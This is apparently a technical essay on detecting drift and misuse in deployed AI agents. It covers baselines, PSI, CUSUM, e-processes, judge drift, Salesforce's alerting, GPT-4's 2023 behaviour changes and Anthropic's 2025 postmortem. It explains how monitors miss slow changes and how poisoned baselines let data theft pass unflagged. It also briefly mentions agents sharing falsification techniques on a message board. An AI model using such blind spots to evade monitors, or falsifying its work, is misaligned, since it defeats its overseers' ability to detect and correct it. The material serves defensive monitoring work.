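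To detect drift, an operator also needs to know how much daily or weekly averages vary. Dividing the spread of single runs by the square root of the number of runs usually gives too small a figure, because a product launch or a school holiday affects many runs at once. The observed spread of past weekly averages is a safer guide.

### Fixed and rolling baselines

A fixed baseline describes one chosen period, such as the first month after release. A rolling baseline moves forward with time, for example by averaging the previous seven days. It adapts to new users and seasonal work, but it can also adapt to the change that the operator wants to find.

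If a metric rises by 0.05 standard deviations a day, today's value is always about 0.2 standard deviations above the mean of the previous seven days, because those days are on average four days old (4 × 0.05 = 0.2). An alert set at 3 standard deviations above that rolling mean would probably never fire, however far the metric rose. The metric would pass the same threshold after 60 days if it were measured against a fixed baseline. An intermediate option is to compare today's value with the rolling mean from 30 days ago.

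| Days since the rise began | Above the seven-day rolling mean | Above the rolling mean of 30 days ago | Above the fixed baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 30 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 60 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| 90 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 4.5 |

These are expected distances. Each day's value also varies by about one standard deviation, so a single day could cross the limit of 3 well before day 60. Sequential tests, which accumulate evidence from day to day, can detect the trend even earlier.

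When a metric jumps by 3 standard deviations and stays there, the rolling baseline gives a clear signal on the first day but none a week later, because all seven days in its window are then at the new level. The fixed baseline keeps signalling, which is useful if nobody has dealt with the problem but tiresome if a planned update caused the jump. Operators therefore have good reason to use a rolling baseline to detect unusual days and a fixed one to detect slow change. When someone replaces the fixed baseline, the operator should keep the old one and record who approved the change and why. Otherwise a series of resets that each look reasonable will act like a rolling baseline and miss slow change.

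### Salesforce's three baselines

Salesforce, the business software company, has given one of the more detailed public accounts of baselines for AI agents in use. Customers build their own agents with its Agentforce product, so Salesforce cannot write one description of correct behaviour for all of them. *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts*, a March 2026 conference talk by Rittinghouse and Huang, describes a system that reduces about 1.8 million prompts a day to fewer than 30 alerts without reading what customers typed. According to a third-party summary of the transcript, also titled *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts* (2026), Salesforce monitors 55,000 customer organisations and more than 12,000 active agents daily.

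The system compares each session with baselines for the user, the agent and the organisation. It tracks how often the agent queries the database, what proportion of the data it reads, and whether it opens sensitive or rarely used fields. Each day's sessions update a rolling profile. The system scores a new session by how many standard deviations it lies from that profile, then combines the scores from the three levels to set the alert's priority. It works in batches, so an alert arrives 12 to 24 hours after the event, by which time an agent could have finished copying a database.

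The team also discarded a measure of query complexity. They had built it because they expected attackers to write complicated database queries, but the agents write the queries themselves, so the measure mostly reflected how customers had designed their agents. Simple counts of calls and of sensitive records worked better. In a separate talk, *When AI Agents Go Rogue*, Huang (2026) described a proof of concept with more than 30 features, including query keywords, network addresses and the scores of prompt-injection filters. Its logs also had gaps. Salesforce's early engineering logs had a similar problem, since they recorded what had happened but not which user or agent had caused it.

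The summary describes 30 alerts from 1.8 million prompts as a "signal-to-noise ratio" of roughly 60,000 to 1, but this is only the number of prompts per alert. It is good evidence that Salesforce's analysts can manage the workload, but very little evidence that customers are safe. Most of the 30 alerts could be attacks, or none of them, and the detector could have missed a handful of attacks or thousands. The low count also doesn't show that the detector can tell attacks from normal prompts, because anyone can get fewer alerts by raising the threshold, and the speakers recommended tuning the detector to produce the desired number.

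At the time of the talk, the team was still working on a way to score whether past alerts were correct. It was also planning an exercise in which colleagues would stage attacks to see which ones the system caught. If the system caught 15 of 20 attacks, the estimated detection rate would be 75%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 51% to 91%. Real attackers might also behave differently than the colleagues.

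Reviewing a random sample of unflagged activity would test for attacks that nobody thought to stage, but ruling out rare attacks takes a very large sample. If reviewers found no attacks in 3,000 prompts, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.1% at 95% confidence, or 1,800 prompts a day. Salesforce's privacy rules also prevent reviewers from reading the prompts.

### Agents without a stable normal

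A baseline is useful only if an agent's past behaviour is a guide to its present behaviour. This is doubtful when the agent runs for only twenty minutes, when its developers change its instructions every week, or when its users make very different requests on the same day, such as a poem and a tax calculation.

*Statistical foundations of audit trail analysis for the detection of computer misuse* (Helman and Liepins, 1993) models normal use and misuse as two random processes and proves that the difference between them limits the accuracy of any detector. For example, suppose every theft by an email agent involves sending an attachment outside the company. An operator using this feature alone can catch every theft only by flagging every run that sends an attachment outside. This also flags 1% of harmless runs if 1% of them send attachments outside, but 40% if the agent's work is so varied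 that 40% do. The paper also assumes that both processes stay the same over time, which is not true of agents that change.

Developers can build a separate baseline for each version of an agent and each type of task, such as lookups or audits. This can replace one wide range of behaviour with several narrow ones, but it also divides the data. Suppose a baseline needs 3,800 runs. An agent with 400 runs a day collects that many in under ten days, but if the runs are split equally among ten task types, each type needs 95 days. If the developers change the agent every month, none of those baselines will ever be complete.

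Starting a new baseline with each version can also hide drift caused by the update. To avoid this, the operator can run the old and new versions on the same test tasks before release and decide whether the differences are acceptable. The new version should get its own baseline only after that decision.

Another reply is to compare an agent with its peers, meaning other agents that do similar work. This lets the operator judge an agent that has no history. A simple method combines the agent's own average with the group's:

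estimate = (*n* × agent's average + *k* × group's average) / (*n* + *k*)

where *n* is the number of runs by the agent and *k* controls how much weight the group gets. The more that agents in the group differ from one another, the smaller *k* should be. If the group averages 6 tool calls and a new agent averages 12 over its first five runs, setting *k* to 20 gives an estimate of 7.2. After 100 runs with the same average, the estimate is 11.

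Comparing an agent with its peers fails when the peers change together, which can happen when a model they share is updated. In the July incident, agents exchanged falsification techniques on a message board, so a baseline built only from the agents on that board would have included some of the falsification as normal behaviour. A fixed baseline from an earlier period can reveal a shared change that a comparison with current peers would miss.

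Salesforce's *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts* also disputes the premise of the objection, reporting that agents' behaviour is more constrained and predictable than people's. Agent-level baselines produced substantially fewer false positives than user-level ones alone, though the summary gives no rates. The claim is plausible for an agent built to handle refunds or look up orders, but less so for a general-purpose agent that can write and run its own programs.

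The objection is therefore strongest against detecting small changes in agents with broad, shifting tasks. Large changes take much less data to detect. By the same formula, a rise from 2% to 20% requires only about 50 runs per period. Some useful features also stay stable when tasks vary. For example, an agent may write about a different subject every hour and still have no reason to contact a mail server outside the company.

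### New agents and compromised histories

A new agent has no baseline, which engineers call the cold-start problem. At Salesforce, analysts expect about 14 days of noisy alerts from each new agent, and the team advises labelling these as warm-up alerts so that analysts do not lose trust in the system. Two weeks of data may still be too little to detect subtle changes. Based on Salesforce's totals, each agent receives an average of 150 prompts per day, or 2,100 in two weeks, fewer than the 3,800 observations needed to tell a 2% rate from a 3% rate. An agent that exists for less than two weeks never leaves the warm-up period, so its operator has to rely on peer comparisons and permissions.

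Tests before release can supply some of the missing history. In later work on the same method, *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998) collected normal behaviour by deliberately exercising a program's functions and by recording its use in a live environment. Artificial tests give the operator more control over what enters the baseline, but they omit whatever the testers did not think of. Live data shows what users actually do, but it may include an attack.

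A baseline learned from an already compromised system will treat the attack as normal. Suppose an agent usually sends about 10 attachments a day, with a standard deviation of 2, but an attacker makes it send 60 on three days of a 14-day learning period. The average and standard deviation both rise to about 21. An alert set three standard deviations above the average would then require more than 80 attachments in a day, so the attacker could make the agent send 60 every day without triggering it.

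The median helps because it stays close to 10. But it fails once the attacker is active on more than half of the days, and waiting longer does not help if the compromise began before the records did. OpenAI's agents, for instance, began using the package store three months before the July alert, so a baseline of the store's traffic from May or June could have included activity that later mattered.

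An operator who suspects this needs a reference from outside the affected history. One such reference is the agent's written purpose and permissions. If nobody can explain why an invoicing agent contacts a particular server, it is not reassuring that the agent has always done so. The operator can also rerun old requests on a clean copy of the agent in an isolated environment and compare its tool calls with the recorded ones. Differences larger than the copy's own variation between runs deserve investigation, although a clean copy will reproduce the problem if the fault lies in the model or its instructions.

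Many systems exclude flagged runs from the baseline to keep anomalies out of it. If reviewers do not check those runs, the baseline gradually loses legitimate but rare behaviour. A system that discards the most extreme 1% of runs at each update will estimate a narrower normal range every time, then flag and discard more of the remaining runs. It is safer to hold flagged runs back until a person has judged them and then return the harmless ones to the baseline.

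## Statistical tests for detecting change

Suppose the email agent's average evaluation score falls from 0.90 to 0.84 in a month. Users may have started sending harder requests. The company may have banned sending contracts by email, so a reply that was correct in May is wrong in June. The provider may have updated the agent's model. Or the agent may be working as before, and the judge, the model that assigns the scores, may now give lower scores to the same replies. The drop in the average is consistent with all four explanations, and each needs a different fix.

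### Four things that can change

The first two explanations are usually described using the joint probability P(X, Y), where X is the input and Y is the correct output. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) distinguishes three cases. In covariate shift, P(X) changes while P(Y|X), the probability of each correct output given the input, stays the same. In concept drift, P(Y|X) changes while P(X) stays the same. In label shift, P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays the same, as when phishing emails become more common but look the same as before.

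Researchers use these terms inconsistently. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) applies "concept drift" to any change in P(X, Y), including a change in the inputs alone. *Frouros* (2022), which describes a software library for drift detection, reserves it for a change in P(Y|X), whether or not the inputs change too. According to *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022), researchers proposed a standard vocabulary in 2012, but new terms have kept appearing. Naming the distribution that changed is safer than relying on these terms.

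These definitions describe the data and not the system that processes it, so an operator of a language model has to add two cases, an updated model and an updated judge.

| What changes | In symbols | Example | Comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | P(X) | Users send harder requests | Old requests against new ones |
| Relation between input and correct output | P(Y given X) | The company bans emailing contracts | Old requests with newly written correct answers |
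| Model's behaviour on the same inputs | P(output given X) | The provider updates the model | A fixed set of tasks, run again |
| Measuring instrument | P(score given X and output) | The judge model gets a new version | Old outputs, scored again |

The second kind of change is the hardest to detect automatically. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) describes a case in which the correct answers change but the distribution of the inputs does not. A ban on emailing contracts is one example, because Dana's requests look the same the day after. *Concept Drift and Covariate Shift Detection Ensemble with Lagged Labels* (2020) suggests using a shift in the inputs as an early indicator when correct answers arrive late, but that would not help with the ban.

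Agents complicate the first and third rows. After the first step, much of an agent's input is text it produced or fetched, so an updated model will also change the inputs of later steps. Operators should therefore look for input changes in the users' requests. When they rerun the fixed tasks, they should replay stored tool results where possible, because a web page may have changed since the last run.

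Changes also differ in timing. *Online Drift Detection with Maximum Concept Discrepancy* (2024) lists sudden, gradual, incremental and recurring drift. For example, a model update usually causes sudden drift, and month-end invoicing causes recurring drift.

### Comparing two samples

The simplest tests compare a sample from the baseline with a recent one. For data that fall into categories, such as which tool the agent called, a common measure is the population stability index (PSI). If category *i* has share *p*ᵢ in the baseline and *q*ᵢ in the new period,

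PSI = Σ (*q*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ) × ln(*q*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ)

Suppose 60% of the agent's tool calls were searches, 30% read a document and 10% sent an email, and the shares are now 50%, 30% and 20%. The PSI is 0.1 × 0.182 + 0 + 0.1 × 0.693, or about 0.088. Banks use the index to monitor credit scores, and their usual rule of thumb treats a value below 0.1 as stable and one above 0.25 as a large change. This rule would classify the agent's behaviour as stable even though the share of its calls that send email has doubled.

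The rule also doesn't adjust for sample size. With ten categories and only 100 independent observations in each period, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 9 × (1/100 + 1/100) = 0.18. With a million observations in each, chance would almost never produce a PSI as large as 0.001. Operators should therefore calculate the range of PSI values that chance would produce at their sample sizes.

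The PSI is the sum of two Kullback-Leibler divergences, one in each direction. The divergence of the new shares from the old is

KL(*Q*‖*P*) = Σ *q*ᵢ × ln(*q*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ)

which comes to 0.047 in the example, against 0.040 in the other direction. It measures how badly the old shares predict the new data, and is useful when the baseline is a model of what should happen. If the agent calls a tool that never appears in the baseline, *p*ᵢ is zero and both this divergence and the PSI become infinite. That may be worth an alert, but an infinite value can't rank one change against another.

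The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids the problem by comparing both sets of shares with their average, *M* = (*P* + *Q*)/2:

JS = ½ KL(*P*‖*M*) + ½ KL(*Q*‖*M*)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the same whichever distribution comes first, and it never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.693. In the example, it is 0.011. It suits data whose categories come and go, such as web domains or tools that developers add and remove.

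Sorting a continuous quantity, such as tokens per run, into categories throws information away. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test instead compares the two cumulative distributions *F*, the share of runs at or below each value:

*D* = max over *x* of |*F*_old(*x*) − *F*_new(*x*)|

Suppose 70% of the old runs used 20,000 tokens or fewer, but only 58% of the new ones did. Then *D* is at least 0.12. With *n* and *m* runs in the two samples, the threshold at the 5% significance level is about 1.36 × √((*n* + *m*)/(*n* × *m*)). For 400 runs each, this is 0.096, so the test detects a change. The test is poor at detecting rare extremes, because if 1% of runs start copying enormous files, *D* moves by at most 0.01.

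Text needs a different approach. A model can convert each request into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers, such that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two sets of embeddings through a similarity function *k*, which is close to 1 for near neighbours and close to 0 for distant ones:

MMD² = average *k*(old, old) + average *k*(new, new) − 2 × average *k*(old, new)

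If the average similarity is 0.50 among old requests, 0.54 among new ones and 0.46 between the two groups, MMD² is 0.50 + 0.54 − 2 × 0.46 = 0.12. To test whether chance could explain this figure, the operator shuffles the "old" and "new" labels and recalculates MMD², perhaps 1,000 times. If only three shuffles give 0.12 or more, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. When users send many requests each, the operator should shuffle the labels by user rather than by request, since otherwise one new user who sends many requests could look like a general change.

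A maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) test on request embeddings can detect a new topic that nobody thought to count, but it doesn't identify the topic, so somebody has to read the requests that differ most from the old ones. If the provider updates the embedding model, the operator must recompute the old embeddings with the new version before comparing them with new ones.

### Control charts and CUSUM

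Two-sample tests require somebody to choose the periods. A sequential test instead updates a statistic with each new observation. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) writes the time of the alarm as

*τ* = inf{*t* ≥ 1 : *W*ₜ(*Z*₁, …, *Z*ₜ) > *b*}

which is the first time *t* at which a statistic *W*, calculated from the data *Z* so far, exceeds a limit *b*. Raising *b* makes false alarms rarer and detection slower.

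The oldest version is the control chart, which factories use to monitor production. Here *W* is the distance of the latest observation from the baseline mean, usually with a limit of three standard deviations. The chart uses only the latest observation, so ten slightly high days in a row don't trigger an alarm.

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds them up. If *z* is the latest observation's distance above the baseline mean in standard deviations, then

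*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *z*ₜ − 0.5)

and the chart raises an alarm when *S* exceeds 5. Subtracting 0.5 pulls the sum towards zero while nothing has changed, and the reset at zero stops a long good period from offsetting later bad news. The 0.5 is half the size of the shift that the operator most wants to detect, here one standard deviation. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, cites a proof that this choice gives the shortest average delay for that shift among all charts with the same false-alarm interval.

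*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, works through 15 simulated observations whose mean rises by 1.3 standard deviations after the seventh. None of them reaches three standard deviations, so a control chart would have missed the change. CUSUM finds it at observation 12:

| Observation | *z* | *S* |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 8 (first after the shift) | 1.95 | 1.59 |
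| 9 | 1.89 | 2.99 |
| 10 | 1.86 | 4.35 |
| 11 | 1.14 | 4.98 |
| 12 | 1.43 | 5.91 (alarm) |

An investigator also wants to know when the change began. Bourazas gives the usual estimate, which is the first observation after *S* was last zero. In this example that is observation 2, six observations before the real change, because some high early values kept *S* slightly above zero. Investigators matching an alarm to a software release should therefore check a range of dates.

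The same chapter gives the average number of observations before an alarm:

| Shift in the mean, in standard deviations | Three-sigma chart | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

CUSUM detects a shift of one standard deviation about four times as fast as the three-sigma chart, with fewer false alarms. The three-sigma chart is slightly faster for very large shifts, so many operators run both.

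These figures are for charts that detect both rises and falls, while the formula above detects only rises. By the conversion rule in Bourazas, monitoring one direction doubles the false-alarm interval to about 931 observations and hardly affects the delay. The interval for a one-sided three-sigma chart is 741 observations, according to Maghsoodloo (2013), in *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts*. The one-sided CUSUM would raise a false alarm about every two and a half years with daily observations, or every 39 days with hourly ones.

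### What a lower false-alarm rate costs

The next table is for the one-sided CUSUM. Its alarm limits come from Bourazas, and its delays come from an approximation by David Siegmund that Bourazas and Maghsoodloo both reproduce.

| Average observations between false alarms | Alarm limit | Average delay, shift of 1 | Average delay, shift of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.2 | 4.8 | 11 |
| 100 | 2.8 | 6.1 | 16 |
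| 200 | 3.5 | 7.4 | 22 |
| 500 | 4.4 | 9.1 | 31 |
| 1,000 | 5.1 | 10.5 | 39 |

Making false alarms twenty times rarer roughly doubles the delay in detecting the larger shift. This is worthwhile for slow changes in quality, but not if each observation covers a day and the agent is leaking documents.

The table assumes that the operator knows the baseline exactly and that observations are independent. Neither is true of most agents. An operator who estimates the mean from 16 days of data will typically be wrong by about a quarter of a standard deviation. If the estimate is too low by that much, a chart designed to raise a false alarm every 200 observations will raise one about every 56. Dependence can make false alarms even more frequent. In an example from Bourazas, half of each observation's deviation from the mean carries over to the next, and the interval between false alarms falls from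 200 observations to 38. Daily figures for an agent often behave like this. The usual remedy is to predict each day's value from the preceding ones and apply CUSUM to the prediction errors.

For counts, the operator subtracts a different constant. To detect a rise from 2 to 3 refusals per batch of 100 runs, the formula in Bourazas amounts to adding each batch's refusals to a running total and subtracting 2.47.

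### Page-Hinkley and ADWIN

Both methods so far need a baseline mean in advance. The Page-Hinkley test is a variant of CUSUM that estimates the mean from the stream. It adds up *x*ₜ − (mean so far) − *δ*, where *x*ₜ is the latest value and *δ* is a small tolerance, and raises an alarm when the total is more than a limit *λ* above its lowest point. Like a rolling baseline, it can miss a slow rise.

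ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, keeps a window of recent data and considers many ways of splitting it into an older and a newer part. If the two means differ by more than chance would allow, it reports a change and drops the older part. For values between 0 and 1, the original limit for parts of sizes *n*₀ and *n*₁ in a window of *n* is

*ε* = √[(1/*n*₀ + 1/*n*₁) × ln(4*n*/*δ*) / 2]

where *δ* is the false-alarm probability for that window. With 500 observations on each side and *δ* = 0.05, *ε* is 0.15. ADWIN would notice a score falling from 0.90 to 0.70 but not one falling to 0.84. Versions that use the data's actual variance are more sensitive.

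*When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) compared change detectors on 10,000 synthetic streams, each with 2,500 normal observations followed by 2,500 changed ones. The task was predicting numbers, which is much simpler than anything a language-model agent does. ADWIN raised a false alarm on 0.9% of the streams and detected sudden changes after 27 observations on average. Page-Hinkley raised a false alarm on 99.6% of the streams. Farran left every detector at its library's default settings, so these results are mostly evidence against using default thresholds on data of a different scale.

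### Testing again every day

A test at the 5% level that is run daily on fresh data has a 51% chance of raising at least one false alarm within two weeks and is almost certain to raise one within a year. Reusing old data in each test makes false alarms accumulate more slowly but doesn't stop them.

Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, measured the effect on scores from a language-model judge. The test compared a rolling window with the baseline at the 5% level after every new observation, which Li describes as standard industry practice. It raised a false alarm on 75% of unchanged streams from one dataset and 67% from another, although each stream contained only 240 relevant observations. When Li introduced a change into streams from the first dataset, the test raised an alarm before the change in 16 of 60 runs.

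Anytime-valid tests allow the operator to check the results as often as they like. They work like a bet against the claim that nothing has changed. Suppose the agent normally refuses 2% of requests, and the operator starts with one unit of imaginary money. Each refusal multiplies the money by 1.5, and each request the agent doesn't refuse multiplies it by 0.97/0.98, or about 0.99. If the refusal rate is still 2%, the average multiplier is 0.02 × 1.5 + 0.98 × (0.97/0.98) = 1, so the bet is fair. The chance of a fair bettor's money *ever* reaching 1/*α* times the starting sum is at most *α*, a result known as Ville's inequality (1939). An operator who raises an alarm only when the money reaches 20 units has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, however long the test runs. Statisticians call the running total an e-process.

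If the refusal rate is 3% from the start, the money reaches 20 units after about 1,350 runs on average. A later change is harder to detect because this bet slowly loses money while nothing changes. After 50,000 normal runs, it would need about 44,000 runs at the new rate just to recover. Farran's method deals with this by starting a new bet at every observation. The bet that starts at observation *τ* gets a share 1/(*τ*(*τ* + 1)) of the money. These shares add up to 1, so Ville's inequality still applies. In the refusal example, this would cut the delay to about 11,000 runs.

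A CUSUM built from the same multipliers, and set to give at most one false alarm per 50,000 runs on average, would detect the change in about 4,900 runs. The anytime-valid method takes about twice as long but gives a much stronger guarantee, at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole life of the system. Whether that justifies the delay depends on how disruptive false alarms are. In Farran's tests, the anytime-valid method was also slower than ADWIN, taking 77 observations against 27 to detect a sudden change and 1,919 against 115 for one that spread gradually through the input space. However, ADWIN's low false-alarm figure covered only 2,500 observations, and its guarantee applies to one window at a time.

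The refusal bet assumed that the normal rate was exactly 2%. Conformal test martingales avoid such assumptions by betting on ranks. If nothing has changed, the newest run's token use is equally likely to take any rank among the runs so far. If new runs keep ranking near the top, a bet on high ranks makes money.

*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) explains that evidence of a change fades with this method, as it does with a rolling baseline, because runs from after the change join the pool that later runs are ranked against. The paper builds on a variant that ranks every new run against a fixed reference set and subtracts a penalty, because a finite reference set describes normal behaviour imperfectly.

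*WATCH* (2025) develops a weighted version of conformal test martingales for monitoring AI deployments. It describes the standard version as a test of whether the data are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. An agent that works differently at weekends fails that condition in its first week. The guarantee limits false alarms only when nothing changes, but operators also want no alarms when the changes are ordinary. They can reduce such alarms by ranking Saturdays only against other Saturdays, or by testing prediction errors.

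### Trials on language models

Li used e-processes to tell a decline in the product from a change in the judge that scores it. Before monitoring starts, the operator sets aside a few hundred items with human ratings, called anchors. The current judge keeps rescoring the anchors, and one e-process tests whether the gap between its scores and the human ratings has changed. The anchors and their human ratings are fixed, so only a change in the judge can change this gap. A second e-process tests the product's own scores. If both raise an alarm, the method attributes the change to the judge, unless the anchors' alarm came much later than the product's.

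Li tested this method on stored answers and summaries, in streams of 1,200 items with a change after the first 300. In one trial, a newer Gemini model replaced the judge and raised scores by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 anchors and one rescoring for every five items, the method detected the change in 60 of 60 runs on the first dataset and 50 of 60 on the second. The median delay was about 500 items or more. A Page-Hinkley test whose threshold Li had calibrated on unchanged streams kept false alarms under control but detected the change in only 8% of runs on the first dataset and 40% on the second.

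A stricter scoring prompt was a harder test because it made the product look worse. With the longest waiting period between the two alarms, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on the first dataset and in every run on the second. Accuracy also depended heavily on the number of anchors. In a trial that artificially lowered the judge's scores, using 50 anchors and one rescoring for every 20 items, the method wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs on the first dataset, because the product's alarm came hundreds of items before the judge's. The accurate version cost about 64% as much as having the expensive judge score everything.

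These results are encouraging, but the setting was favourable. Although the judge changes were real, Li assembled the streams from stored items, so they lacked the variation that weekends and product launches cause in live traffic.

*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports much worse results for detecting decline within long conversations. In a replay with thresholds set to allow false alarms 5% of the time, the best detector found 6.7% of the changes, barely better than chance. The models' performance started to fall at the first turn, so the detectors had no stable period to use as a baseline.

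The researchers then removed this background decline and added a scheduled one. They developed detection rules on GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B. CUSUM found 6 of 18 drifting conversations with one model and 1 of 18 with the other. A simpler threshold rule found 11 and 16, but raised false alarms on 6 and 3 of the 12 conversations without drift. The samples are small and the models are old, but the textbook delay of ten observations depends on a stable baseline and a correctly scaled *z*, and an operator cannot assume that either will carry over from one model to another.

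### Hundreds of metrics

An operator who tests 300 unchanged metrics at the 5% level should expect 15 false alarms. Similarly, if each of 300 independent one-sided CUSUM charts raises a false alarm every 931 days on average, together they raise one about every three days.

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error among the tests, so each of 300 tests would run at 0.05/300. To restore the 931-day interval for the whole set of charts, the operator would raise each alarm limit from 5 to about 10.7, and the average delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation would grow from about 10 days to 22. The delay grows much more slowly than the number of metrics. Li applies the same correction to the anchors, where five scoring criteria and two directions make ten bets. At a permitted error of 10%, each bet must reach 100 units instead of 10.

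Bonferroni limits the chance of even one false alarm, which is stricter than many operators need. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. It sorts the *m* metrics by *p*-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if nothing has changed) and finds the largest *i* for which the *i*th smallest *p*-value is at most *i* × *q*/*m*, where *q* is the acceptable share. The metrics with the *i* smallest *p*-values raise alarms. With 300 metrics and *q* = 10%, a single alarm would require a *p*-value of at most 0.00033, but ten metrics could all raise alarms if the tenth smallest *p*-value were at most 0.0033. The basic procedure handles one batch of tests, so running it every day brings back the problem of repeated looks.

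Tracking fewer metrics would also reduce false alarms, but it can hide changes that affect only some tasks. Li simulated a mild fall in quality confined to one topic and one scoring criterion. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected it, however many items the expensive judge scored, while one with a separate test for each topic did. A sensible compromise is to drop redundant metrics, such as cost when tokens are already tracked, before dropping the breakdown by task.

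### Cause and harm

An alarm shows that a statistic has changed, but the change may not be a fault. Farran's detector also raises an alarm when a model's stated probabilities become more accurate. A CUSUM for the mean can raise an alarm when only the spread has changed. In another of Bourazas's examples, a chart with a false-alarm interval of 200 observations raises an alarm after about 15 observations if the standard deviation doubles and the mean stays the same.

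The comparisons in the first table help narrow down the cause. If the email agent's score has fallen to 0.84, the operator can have the current judge rescore last month's outputs. If their scores also drop by 0.06, the judge has probably changed. If they don't, the operator can rerun the fixed tasks several times each, to allow for normal variation, and compare the results with last month's. A lower score on these tasks suggests a change in the model, its instructions or its tools, and the version fields in the trace may show which. If the fixed-task scores haven't fallen either, the remaining possible causes are changes in the users' requests or in the correct answers, and a person has to read some of the runs.

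Statistical significance is also a poor guide to harm, especially in large systems. In a service with a million independent runs a day, a rise in the refusal rate from 2.00% to 2.05% is more than three standard errors above the baseline, but it amounts to 500 extra refusals a day, some of them probably justified. Ten successful thefts among the same million runs would barely change any daily average.

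## Drift measured in deployed models and agents

In 2023, researchers disagreed about whether GPT-4 had become worse or had only changed its behaviour. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The revised version of the paper tested whether the models could identify primes among 1,000 numbers, half of which were prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, about what guessing would give, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

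The prompt told the models to reason step by step. GPT-4's answers averaged 638 characters in March and four in June, because the June version gave only a verdict, without the reasoning. When Chen and colleagues left out the instruction, accuracy fell from 59.6% in March to 51.0% in June. That is a drop of about 9 points, compared with about 33 with the instruction, so most of the decline came from the June version not following it.

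In AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) replied that the paper had measured behaviour, not capability. They explained that a model may have an ability and not show it in response to a particular prompt. They also found a flaw in the prime test. The original dataset contained only primes, according to TechTalks' *The truth about ChatGPT's degrading capabilities* (2023). The March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite", so a change in guess looked like a collapse in skill. The decline disappeared in a test on 500 composite numbers.

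That objection doesn't explain the revised result. A model that always guessed "prime" would score 50% on the balanced set, not 84%. The model also reached the correct conclusion in seven of the eight March answers that Chen and colleagues inspected by hand. The broader distinction still holds, since a model that stops writing out its reasoning may still be able to reason. Narayanan and Kapoor later reported that slightly different prompts brought the ability back. Zou himself told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it was very difficult to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse.

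Whether a model has lost an ability or only changed its behaviour mostly affects how an operator fixes the problem. If the ability remains, rewording the prompt may be enough. But a change in behaviour can break software just as thoroughly as a lost ability. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) recounts that Chen and colleagues found more formatting mistakes in GPT-4's programs in June, and that the share that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

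### Testing an interface from outside

Chen and colleagues could compare the two versions directly because OpenAI offered both as dated snapshots. Customers often have only a model's name, and the provider may change the model served under that name, for example by storing its weights at lower precision to save money, adding a watermark to its text, or training it further.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, used a two-sample test to check whether a provider was serving an altered model. The customer sends the same prompts to the provider and to a trusted copy of the model, then compares the two sets of answers using maximum mean discrepancy with a simple measure of string similarity. With an average of ten samples per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against a range of alterations. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial endpoints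 serving four of Meta's Llama models and found that the answers from 11 endpoints differed from those produced by the weights Meta had released.

If the false-positive rate was 5%, chance would account for one or two of those 11. The rest were real differences, although a difference can be harmless. Llama's weights are public, so anyone can run a trusted copy for comparison. Customers of a closed model have to compare its answers with ones they saved earlier. This can reveal a change since then, but not whether the model was originally as advertised.

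Token probabilities carry much more information than sampled text. Suppose an update lowers the probability of a particular first word from 0.60 to 0.58. A customer who sees only the chosen words needs about 9,500 answers from each period to detect this, according to the sample-size formula for comparing two rates. A customer who can read the probability needs only enough readings to average out the rounding differences between identical requests. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin et al., 2025) used this approach with requests for a single token and detected changes as small as one step of additional training, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods.

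However, many providers don't reveal these probabilities, and a test this sensitive may react to a hardware change that no user would notice. The test also doesn't show which behaviour has changed, so the customer still needs to test the model on the tasks that matter.

### Anthropic's three faults

Providers can miss a decline in their own services. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes faults that lowered the quality of its Claude models for several weeks, although none involved a new model.

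On 5 August, Anthropic's system began sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first. A routine change to the distribution of traffic on 29 August increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Anthropic introduced two more faults on 25 August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other interfered with selecting the most probable token. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September and reversed the other changes between 2 and 12 September, though the routing fix took longer to reach every platform.

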